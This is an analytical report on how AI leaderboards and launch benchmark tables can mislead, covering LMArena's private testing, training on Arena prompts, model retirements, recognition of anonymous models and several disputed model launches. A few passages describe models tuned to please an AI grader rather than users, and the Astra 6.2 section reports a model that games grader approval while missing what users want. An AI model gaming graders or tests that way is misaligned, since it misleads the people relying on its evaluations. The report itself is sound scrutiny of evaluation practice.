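A daily maximum exaggerates the differences, because Arena showed new models more often until they had enough votes. Under the weights LMArena published in May 2025, a new model had a weight of 5, a model in the top ten had 3, and most others had 1. With about 40 models on the site, a new one would have taken part in roughly 15% of contests, less than half the peaks of 34%. Arena either used different weights earlier in the year or made exceptions, and it didn't explain which in its reply.

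Showing a model more often doesn't in itself raise its score. The Bradley–Terry formula accounts for unequal numbers of contests, and extra votes mainly make a score more precise. In July 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began giving less weight to contests between models that met often, which widened the margins of error and produced more ties. Frequent appearances benefit a developer more through the data they provide, and reweighting the votes doesn't change how much data the developer gets.

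Developers that published their weights and let others run the model also learned less from the same number of contests. A developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every question Arena sends to it. When another company hosts the model, as often happens with open weights, the developer may see none of those questions. It could use public data or, under Arena's policy at the time, request up to 20% of the data involving its model.

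Entering private variants also lets a developer collect more prompts. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. A company could therefore have good reason to enter many variants even if it did not intend to publish the one that happened to score highest.

### Training on Arena's questions

Visitors to Arena write their own questions, and many of these are duplicates. Singh and colleagues found that removing duplicates from the questions Cohere received between November 2024 and April 2025 shrank the set by about 20% on average. In January, 7.3% of December's questions came up again word for word, or 9% counting near-copies. Anyone who had December's questions would have had a small advantage in January.

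Not all repeated questions affected the ranking. Arena already limited how many votes it counted on very common questions, and in July 2025 it tightened that filter, which then discarded about 10% of all votes. The mix of questions also keeps changing. Russian questions rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Old data therefore loses value, which favors developers who receive a steady supply of new data.

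To find out how much such data could help, the researchers trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model. All three had the same amount of training and differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena contests. The rest came from Cohere's usual mix of instruction following, mathematics, code and other languages. The researchers tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and picked the better one.

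| Share of training material from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The researchers describe the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard as a relative gain of 112%. LMArena answered that ArenaHard is a fixed test that a language model grades, with no human votes, so the result is not evidence of gains on Arena itself.

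Arena is right about the 112% figure. The researchers chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation describes models in general and might not hold for models trained on this kind of material, which might learn to please GPT-4o more than they please people. If human voters had reacted exactly as GPT-4o did, the improvement against this one opponent would have equaled about 200 points of Arena score. Nobody has checked how much of that improvement would remain if people voted instead.

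The experiment is still the best direct evidence that Arena's data is worth having. The gain was very large for a first attempt in which the researchers did not try to find the best training recipe. Most of it came from raising Arena's share of the training data from zero to 30%, so a developer would not need to devote most of its training to the leaderboard.

It is less clear whether the models became more useful. Singh and colleagues point out that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell slightly, and they take this as a sign that the gains were specific to Arena. But MMLU is a poor test of that, because a model can become much better at answering people's questions without learning any new facts, and Arena's questions come from real people. A better test would have used questions from customers who had never visited Arena, since they may want different things.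 Arena's visitors included many developers, and the site limited questions to 12,000 characters, which ruled out much office work with long documents.

### Retired models

Arena regularly retires models from its contests. At the time of the audit it officially listed 47 as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing. They describe all 205 as silently removed, although some must have been on the official list, because 47 and 205 add up to more than 243. Even if all 47 were among the 205, Arena had retired 158 models without listing them. LMArena did not dispute the finding and promised to mark retired models clearly.

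The researchers also argue that Arena retired open models at a higher rate than closed ones. It had retired about 88% of the open-weight models and 89% of the fully open-source ones, compared with 80% of the closed ones. The gap is modest, since equal rates would have kept only about ten more of the 124 open models. Some of the gap may exist because the open models were weaker, as Arena's rules allowed it to retire models when cheaper and better ones were available.

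Retiring models from the leaderboard can distort the ranking when people's questions change. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two types of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first type but only 20% of the time on the second. The simulated visitors asked mostly for the first type at the start and later moved to the second. When D stayed for the whole period, its later wins counted. When D retired halfway, it had been compared with B mostly on the first type, so B looked stronger than it was, and the order of all four models changed.

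The same thing could happen to a real model that was good at Russian and retired before Russian questions became common. The researchers chose the numbers in their simulation to make the effect visible, so it is weak evidence of how many Arena rankings were wrong. A second simulation showed that retirements can also break the chain of contests that the formula needs to compare old models with new ones.

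### What Arena changed

Arena has fully adopted one of Singh and colleagues' five recommendations, according to *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its policy as of late October 2026.

| Recommendation | Arena's rule in late 2026 | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena gives developers the results of private tests and removes the variants | No |
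| Set a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time | Developers may test several, "subject to our system's constraints" | No |
| Retire equal shares of closed, open-weight and open-source models | Arena retires models case by case, for example when a newer version exists | No |
| Sample models fairly, favoring the pairs whose order is least certain | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments | Partly |
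| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list | Yes |

The list of retired models dates from June 2025. Sampling has changed more gradually. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the April version of the policy, still listed new and leading models as examples of those the company might show more often. By October, Arena had removed the examples but kept the right to make adjustments "for leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". The October version is fairer than the old weights if Arena makes few adjustments, but outsiders would need the full record of contests to check whether it does.

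Arena's main response to private variants is a warning label. The "provisional" label of May 2025 applied only to developers who had tested more than ten models in parallel. Since September 2025, Arena has labeled the score of any model it first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until the model has "enough" fresh votes. The new rule covers more models, but Arena no longer specifies how many votes are enough. The label also doesn't show how many variants the developer tested, which readers would need to know to discount the score.

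Arena now requires at least 1,000 votes, down from the usual 3,000 in 2025, though it says it typically collects more. With only 1,000 votes, the highest-scoring of 27 identical variants would be rated about 22 points too high, compared with 13 points at 3,000 votes. Publishing all the results would address this better than any label. Companies have a commercial reason to object, because the results would reveal what they were working on. Arena could avoid most of this problem by publishing only the number of variants each developer had tested.

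Private tests may also make up a large share of Arena's contests. Arena requires at least one public model in every contest and promises that at least 20% of contests will involve only public models, so unreleased models could appear in up to 80%. Volunteers who come to compare models they can use may spend much of their time helping companies choose between unreleased ones.

Some of the other changes go further than the researchers asked. After Meta launched Llama 4, Arena promised to update its policies (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). A developer whose model gets a leaderboard score before its public release must now confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Arena removes the model if the released version is different or if the developer withdraws access within 30 days. Arena has also added a filter for users with statistically odd voting patterns. In May 2026,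 it began correcting votes from a new type of contest for bias toward the answer on the left and toward models from the company whose model wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

Arena now promises to share less data than it did in 2025. In its May 2025 policy, LMArena said that from July 1 it would share all the votes behind the public leaderboard, so that anyone could reproduce it. In both 2026 versions, the company says only that it releases "a fraction of the data". It has published the code that computes the scores, and people can use a sample of votes to check that the code works, but not to confirm a particular model's rank or repeat the 2025 audit in full. Arena still tells readers that anyone can audit the leaderboard, although that claim fit the 2025 promise better than it fits the current policy.

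### Recognizing anonymous models

A voter who could recognize an anonymous model might favor it or vote against its rivals. *Leaderboard Hacking*, from November 2026, examined this risk using more than 100,000 votes that Arena had published. It found that a determined group of voters could move most models up the ranking. The paper tested this on stored votes, not on the live site, and does not claim that any developer has manipulated the ranking this way.

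*Leaderboard Hacking* reports that open-weight models could be recognized from their anonymous answers with a precision of more than 80%, compared with roughly 40–50% for closed models. Anyone can run an open-weight model and check how well an answer fits it, whereas outsiders can only compare a closed model's answers with other answers it has given. Releasing the weights would therefore make a model easier for both the developer's supporters and its opponents to pick out.

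This gives open-weight developers an opportunity to cheat but also makes them easier to attack, so it is unclear whether they would gain or lose. Arena offers some protection by discarding votes when a visitor has asked a model to identify itself, which happened in fewer than 4% of cases, and by removing users whose votes look arbitrary. Both filters could miss someone who recognized a model from an ordinary answer and voted with some restraint.

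### One ranking for different users

A ranking can mislead buyers even if every developer and voter is honest. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a group of users choosing among six models, called a to f. Sixty percent prefer the models in alphabetical order, and the other 40% prefer them in reverse order. The Bradley–Terry method ranks a first and f last. If everyone tries the top three, the majority will find their favorite, but the other 40% will try only the three models they like least.

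The problem can't be detected from the votes alone, because Haghtalab and colleagues construct a second group with much more varied tastes that produces exactly the same result in every pairwise contest, and so the same ranking. In that group, everyone's favorite is among the top three. They propose a rule that no large group should prefer some lower-ranked model to every model at the top. For a list of three, "large" means more than a third of users, so the 40% in the first example are a large enough group for the ranking to break the rule. In tests based partly on Arena's data, the usual ranking sometimes broke the rule, and their alternative came closer to satisfying it.

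A developer that serves a minority of users very well may therefore rank poorly. A model that 40% of users would pay for could finish last. Arena has partly addressed this by publishing separate rankings, including, since November 2025, eight for occupational fields such as law and medicine. These help when preferences differ by profession, but not when two lawyers want different kinds of answers.

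### How Arena earns its money

When Singh and colleagues carried out their audit, Arena was a former student project that had not yet sold anything. In September 2025 it launched its paid service, AI Evaluations, which offered companies, AI labs and software developers detailed analyses of how models performed with Arena's visitors, samples of the feedback, and guaranteed delivery times. Arena's customers therefore include developers whose models it ranks.

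Arena's annualized revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, reached $30 million by December. It passed $100 million in June 2026, according to the chief executive (Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*). Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, adds that customers pay for what they use, so this income may not recur. Investors valued Arena at $1.7 billion in January and $3.1 billion in October, when it raised another $200 million in a round led by Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

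Arena says its revenue doesn't influence the ranking. When it launched the service, LMArena promised to evaluate all models by the same method with "no preferential treatment", and to rank public models "regardless of any commercial interest". It also promised to keep important datasets public, reserve a sizable part of its sampling for public and open-source models, and offer flexible prices to open-weight developers and nonprofits. Angelopoulos describes the revenue as a way to sustain a free and independent platform. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that Arena argued in its October funding announcement that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI in actual use.

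Neither the launch announcement nor the post about revenue describes an outside auditor who could confirm that Arena keeps these promises, or a separation between the staff who sell evaluations and those who run the leaderboard. They also don't state how much of Arena's revenue comes from the developers it ranks. Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest when bond issuers pay for the ratings.

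Arena has some real protection against crude favoritism because visitors cast the votes, the scoring code is public, and competitors would notice a model that rose for no reason. Influence is more likely to enter through decisions with no single right answer, such as how often to show a model or how many variants a company may test. If developers pay to test unreleased models, as the launch announcement's reference to models "awaiting release" suggests, the limit that Singh and colleagues wanted would now cost Arena money. That doesn't prove that Arena lacks a limit because of revenue, since it also had no limit before it had customers.

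Arena relies more on its own judgment in its newer rankings. Since June 2026 it has ranked agents partly by signs of success and failure in their work, such as whether users have to correct them. In September it changed its measure of how well models respond to correction because it decided the measure was unfair to models that made fewer mistakes. In October it changed how it counts command-line errors, handing part of the decision to a language model, and acknowledged that many models had shifted position as a result. Arena explained both changes publicly, and its reasons make sense. But it sells evaluations to the developers it ranks, and it now also decides what counts as a mistake instead of leaving the ranking to public votes.

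The paid service may affect the competition even if the leaderboard is neutral. Developers who buy detailed feedback can learn what Arena's visitors like, and the training experiment suggests that this knowledge can be very valuable. A company with large revenues can afford more feedback than a university can, whether or not either releases weights. Flexible prices would narrow that gap, though Arena has not said by how much. Buyers could use the feedback to fix faults that annoy everybody, or to make answers more appealing to voters who compare two of them once and see the models' names only after voting.

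## Model launches where the published score and the product differed

When a developer launches a model, it usually publishes a table of scores on tests it chose. It measured many of these scores itself, and it may have tested a different version from the one it released or run the model with software that customers don't use. Buyers still tend to read the scores as a description of the product.

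The launches below show that such practices exist, but not how common they are, because nobody has counted the launches in which the scores matched the product. The launches are also a poor basis for comparing open-weight and closed developers. Anyone can download open weights and rerun a test, so a mismatch is easier to discover in an open-weight launch. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026), a philosophical critique of AI testing, describes widespread intentional misconduct as hard or even impossible to prove.

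### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, in April 2025. In the announcement, which Willison reproduced, Meta called it the best model of its class that could handle both text and images. Meta also reported that "an experimental chat version" scored 1,417 on Arena, which put it in second place.

Meta's published score for Llama 4 Maverick came from Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, a version Meta had tuned for conversation. The downloadable weights were from a different version. Meta disclosed that the scored model was experimental, but Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Meta did not tell readers the result didn't apply to the model they could download.

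LMArena published more than 2,000 head-to-head contests involving the experimental version. The Decoder (2025) found that the model's answers were consistently longer than its rivals', with more formatting and frequent emoticons.

Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many variants and that this one was optimized for chat. LMArena's rules did not forbid customized models, but LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made the customization clearer. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president for generative AI, denied a more serious accusation, that the company had trained its models on test sets. According to Particle's *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*, he blamed differences between cloud services for other people's failure to reproduce Meta's results.

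LMArena then ranked the downloadable version, which came 32nd, behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Skila AI's *Meta's Llama 4 Topped Every Benchmark* (2026). Luck in choosing among Meta's 27 variants would have added only about 13 points, far too few to explain a drop of 30 places. So voters did prefer the chat version, which they couldn't download.

In January 2026 the Financial Times published an interview with Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, who said that the "results were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him more fully as saying the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", which suggests that the practice went beyond Arena. This doesn't contradict Al-Dahle's denial, which was about what Meta trained the models on rather than which versions it tested. LeCun was not a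 neutral witness, because he was leaving to start his own company and was critical of Meta's focus on language models. But his account of several versions fits what LMArena had already established.

Meta's revenue came from advertisers rather than users of Llama, but the misleading score still had severe consequences within the company. LeCun said that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". Zuckerberg then reorganized the company's AI work under new leadership, though only after outsiders had exposed the problem.

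### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI demonstrated o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. The company reported that o3 had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Earlier models such as GPT-4 had scored below 2%, according to Fortune (2025).

Epoch had kept the problems unpublished to keep them out of models' training data. But OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Branford and Kraft report that the two organizations had agreed to keep their partnership secret until o3's launch. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that OpenAI was involved.

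Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke its promise, but access to the problems could still have helped if OpenAI used them to choose between versions of its model. The score may have been accurate, so Branford and Kraft go too far when they argue that such a deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". The secrecy mattered because it kept readers from discounting the score when it was first reported.

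OpenAI released o3 to customers in April 2025, and BusinessGhana reported that it scored lower than OpenAI had first implied. In Epoch's test, it solved about 10% of the problems. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different selection of problems for its earlier result. OpenAI said it had tuned the released model for everyday use and speed. None of these explanations requires cheating, but customers who expected the model demonstrated in December got one that solved less than half as many problems in an independent test.

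More recent results clearly show that language models can solve problems of this kind. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. These results don't show how o3 reached 25% nearly two years earlier.

### Two ARC-AGI-3 scores for the same model

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the games. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the new model scored 99.9%, compared with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

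The three models played under different conditions. Two of the scores came from the foundation's standard harness, which gives every model the same simple interface and keeps only the notes the model writes down between moves. Astra's 99.9% came from a "provider adapter" that uses two features of OpenAI's service to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long conversations so that they still fit in the model's memory.

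ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's results with both, at different settings for how much the model reasons before each move.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. The best run with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard harness.

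OpenAI disclosed the different harness in a footnote, saying that the two settings "better match real-world performance" and did not target this benchmark. This is a good argument, because the features are available to any developer who uses OpenAI's service, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges, so customers can get the model that scored 99.9%. Testing an agent that loses its reasoning after every move is also an odd way to represent a real product. ARC Prize now reports both scores, using the standard harness to compare models on equal terms and the adapter to measure what a model can do with its developer's own tools.

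The comparison with other models is harder to defend. In July OpenAI had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), about GPT-5.6 Sol, so it knew that Sol's 7.8% understated what Sol could do with the same settings. Tripling that figure would give about 23%, still far below Astra. The missing adjustment could matter much more for Claude Opus 5, because TNW reports that it cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. On the standard harness Astra led Opus 5 by 62.7% to 30.2%, but that large lead does not mean that only Astra could finish the games.

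The pattern appeared again in November with GPT-6.2 Astra. It scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

OpenAI also changed several scores in the September announcement after publishing it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page. Astra's rate of false statements on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. On FrontierMath, the score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. Some changes helped competitors, such as those that raised two Claude models' scores on a health test. OpenAI said that most test results vary by a few percentage points from run to run and that it had been correcting the figures to give its best estimates.

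Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy suspected "benchmaxxing", in this case rerunning tests under different conditions to get higher scores. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, replied that versions and settings normally keep changing until the last days before a launch. The ARC-AGI-3 score offers some support for both views. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists listed 98.6%, which matches Astra's result at maximum effort, while the published 99.9% matches Astra's result at high effort. OpenAI probably replaced the first score with the second, in line with its stated rule of reporting the best score at any effort. But picking the best of several runs biases the score upward even when the rule is disclosed.

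Two other scores came from configurations that customers could not use. OpenAI briefly raised GPT-5.6 Sol's result on an internal hacking test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then told Forlini that the higher figure came from a reasoning level it did not sell. The change is hard to see as marketing, because it made Astra's improvement over the older model look smaller. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI ran that test without the safeguards it uses in production. The version it sold at launch refused to write such attacks.

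A model can also disappoint users for reasons other than its harness. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the two models as "a new standard for professional work". Mowshowitz, who collects reactions to new models, found that most of the feedback on Astra was negative. He thinks it solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but often fails to work out what the user wanted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded at the launch that the company had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with". People who post about new models don't represent all customers, and many of them may have been comparing Astra with a model they already liked. Still, OpenAI, which depends heavily on subscribers, released a top-scoring model that it knew was less pleasant to use than it should be.

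### Reports about xAI

Business Insider reported in July 2025 that contractors working through the data company Scale AI were trying to get Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to the top of Arena's web development ranking. The report is about contractors, so it doesn't establish the common claim that xAI told its own staff to aim for a high rank on a coding leaderboard. It also relies on one outlet's account of internal documents. It isn't evidence that Grok's score was misleading, because practice at building web pages could make Grok better for customers too.

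Critics also accused xAI of publishing misleading charts for Grok 3 earlier that year. BusinessGhana lists this accusation, along with the disputes over Llama 4 and FrontierMath, among a growing number of benchmark controversies.

### Kimi K3 and the choice of tests

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, with results on 35 tests, and released the weights eleven days later. K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the tests, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). The dispute over K3 has been about which tests Moonshot chose, and nobody involved claims that the company tested one model and released another.

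Of the 35 tests, 12 involved images, 12 agents, 8 coding, and 3 reasoning and knowledge. Moonshot included no tests of long documents or of dangerous abilities such as hacking, and it did not report how many tokens K3 needed to reach an answer. The tests also included no serious test of mathematics, according to scaling01. Results from other testers were mixed.

| Test | Kimi K3's result |
|---|---|
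| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Third, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Arena's web development ranking | First |
| KernelBench (fast programs for graphics chips) | Level with Claude Fable 5 at the top |
| FrontierMath | Behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older |

The first row supports Moonshot's most striking claim. Artificial Analysis also placed K3 above Opus 4.8, although Opus 4.8 was no longer Anthropic's best model by then. The last row shows how much the choice of tests mattered, because including a few mathematics tests would have made Moonshot's table less impressive.

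To get a broader comparison, scaling01 used Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests without anyone having to choose their weights. It gives each model a capability C. Each test gets a difficulty D and a slope s, which describes how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. The model's expected score is then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The index uses the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. A model therefore gains little from doing well on tests that every strong model passes, and the index can rate it without a result on every test.

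K3's estimated capability was 155.5 (90% interval 153.9 to 158.2), compared with 160 for Fable 5. K3 was about four to five months behind the best American models on this scale, but less than two months behind on the Artificial Analysis index.

These figures are only weak evidence that Moonshot concentrated on the kinds of work that the Artificial Analysis index rewards. From K3's score on that index, scaling01 had predicted a capability of 158.3, which is less than three points above the later estimate and well within the margin of error. The later estimate was also preliminary and relied partly on scores Moonshot reported itself. The shorter gap may matter more to a customer. scaling01 considers the Artificial Analysis index a poor measure of general ability but a good guide to everyday usefulness, because it concentrates on tasks with economic value.

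Moonshot's choice of tests fits both hypotheses about revenue, since coding and agents matter both to its paying customers and in the popular rankings. The table misled anyone who read 30 wins out of 35 as a measure of overall ability, but it also showed K3 losing to Fable 5 on most of the tests.

### Muse Spark 1.3 and borrowed scores

Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic launched models within a few days of one another around the start of September 2026. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compares their results on DeepSWE, a test of models as software engineering agents. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.4%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 74.1%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 67.4%. From these launch figures, a reader would have concluded that Meta had the best model for agentic coding.

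Meta ran Muse Spark itself and took its competitors' DeepSWE scores from a public leaderboard, so the four figures did not come from one experiment. For other tests it used its own runs, official leaderboards or figures that the competitors had published. Meta explained these sources in a document on its methods. Marie sees nothing wrong with quoting another company's result if the conditions match. He objects that a developer can test its new model with the latest harness and the highest reasoning setting, then compare it with older results obtained with less care.

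On such tests, the harness can easily affect a score more than the choice of model does. Marie cites researchers who raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 percentage points without changing the model. By comparison, Muse Spark led Astra by 1.3 points.

The same model could also score very differently in different companies' tables. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Claude Opus 5 scored 75.4% in Anthropic's and Google's tables but 68.3% in Meta's. On AutomationBench, it scored 26.9% in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's. Since Meta's AutomationBench figure was much higher, Meta was not simply lowering its competitors' scores. The companies probably used different versions of the tests or different harnesses, so their tables cannot be combined.

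Independent results support part of Meta's claim. Artificial Analysis ranked Muse Spark 1.3 above Astra on its general index, according to TNW. On its separate index of coding agents, Fable 5.1 led with 70 points and Astra had 67. Fable 5.1 had the lowest of the four launch scores on DeepSWE, but it ranked first when a single tester ran the comparison.

Meta built its launch table this time in much the same way as other developers, whether they made their money from subscriptions, cloud sales or advertising. Google said it took most competitors' scores from the companies' own reports, and Marie found whole rows of figures in OpenAI's table that matched Anthropic's.

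## Re-tests on questions developers could not have seen

A launch table can mislead readers through its choice of tests, its harness or the model version used. Outsiders can avoid much of this by giving the released model new questions. Its score on unseen questions of the same kind and difficulty should be close to its public score, but lower if contamination or benchmark-specific tuning raised the public score.

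New questions are rarely exactly as hard as the old ones, so a drop in one model's score means little unless other models drop less. Suppose models A and B both score 80% on a public benchmark, then 70% and 55% on a private one. The private test may be 10 points harder for everyone, but that doesn't explain B's extra 15-point drop. Tuning to the public benchmark would explain it, but we can infer tuning only if both tests measure the same skill. If the private test also measures something A does better, such as keeping track of a long task, B's score will fall further even if neither developer tuned for the public benchmark.

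### How many months open-weight models trail

A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, measured how long open-weight models took to match closed ones. The analysts set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. For example, OpenAI's closed o1-preview crossed several thresholds on its release on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek's open-weight R1 crossed some of the same ones on January 20, 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. The analysts counted each pair of models only once per benchmark, even if the pair shared several thresholds.

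They dated each gap to the release of the open-weight model. Dating it to the closed model's release would make recent gaps look too short, because the only recent gaps with a known length are those where an open-weight model has already caught up.

The analysis produced about 110 gaps. Open-weight models most recently trailed by 4–6 months on the public benchmarks and by 8–10 months on the private ones. In both sets the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since. The analysts took the difference between the sets as a sign that open-weight developers were training for the tests, failing to filter test questions out of their training data, or both.

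That is a reasonable suspicion, but the two sets share no benchmarks and test different things. The public set includes school mathematics, academic knowledge and coding. The private set includes abstract puzzles, research-level mathematics, questions about very long stories, and software tasks that take people hours. Open-weight models might be further behind on the private set's tasks even if every question in both sets had always been secret. The analysts compared categories and found the largest gap in reasoning, but all three reasoning benchmarks were private, so the data can't show whether the secrecy of the questions or the type of task explains the gap.

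The scores also vary in quality. A single independent tester ran every model under comparable conditions on only six of the 17 benchmarks. Many scores on older public tests, such as MMLU, came from the developers themselves. The first model to cross a threshold is often one that had a lucky run. Testers usually try more closed models than open-weight ones, so luck probably makes the gaps look longer than they are.

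Epoch AI's four-month estimate is close to the figure for public benchmarks. It comes from Epoch's capability index, where a good result on a familiar test can make up for a poor one on an unfamiliar test. If a model's missing results are mostly on private tests, its rating will also depend on public ones. The index averages over many results, so one lucky run affects it less than it would affect a method that looks for the first crossing.

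How far any single open-weight model lags behind commercial ones is very uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, between GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). But its margin of error ran from 148.4 to 159.3, which also includes the score of GPT-5.5 (158.2), released by OpenAI three days after K2.6.

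CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this newer Chinese open-weight model, released on June 16, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released the previous December. At hacking, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reached a similar result for hacking. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives an estimate from Mozilla, the company behind Firefox.

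| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | One index of many tests | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subject areas | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, four subject areas | 6 months |
| UK AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking only | 4–7 months |
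| Mozilla, via Tom's Hardware | Chinese open-weight models | 4 months |

The estimates also differ on the trend. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap had been growing since early 2025, while UK AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025. Both could be right, because they cover different skills. The fall in CAISI's estimates from eight months to six is hard to interpret. GLM-5.2 may have been closer to the best American models than DeepSeek V4 Pro was, but CAISI had also dropped its abstract reasoning test, on which DeepSeek had done badly.

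### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek's own results showed V4 Pro about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and found that V4 Pro performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

CAISI estimated overall ability with a simpler version of the formula behind Epoch's index. It left out the separate slope for each test, and so assumed that an increase in ability helps equally on every type of question. It then rescaled the abilities so that a 200-point lead roughly triples the odds of solving a given task. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro 800, so Opus's odds were about three times as high.

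Two of the nine tests were private. CAISI built one of them, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in a different programming language and hidden test cases check whether the new version works. The other was the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles that a few outside companies may have seen.

| Test | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
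|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles) | Semi-private | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (software) | Private | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Public | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Public | 100% | 92% | 97% |
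| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 99% | 94% | 96% |

Compared with Opus 4.6, DeepSeek's model looks heavily tuned for public tests. It trailed Opus by 17 and 16 points on the two private tests but by only about one point on average on the seven public ones, and it led on four of those.

The comparison with GPT-5.5 makes that reading less convincing. DeepSeek's largest deficit, 39 points, was on the hacking test, which is public (CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from a subset of the tasks). On the mathematics tests, all three models scored above 90%, so any gap had to be small. DeepSeek trailed most on the harder tests, whether or not the questions were secret.

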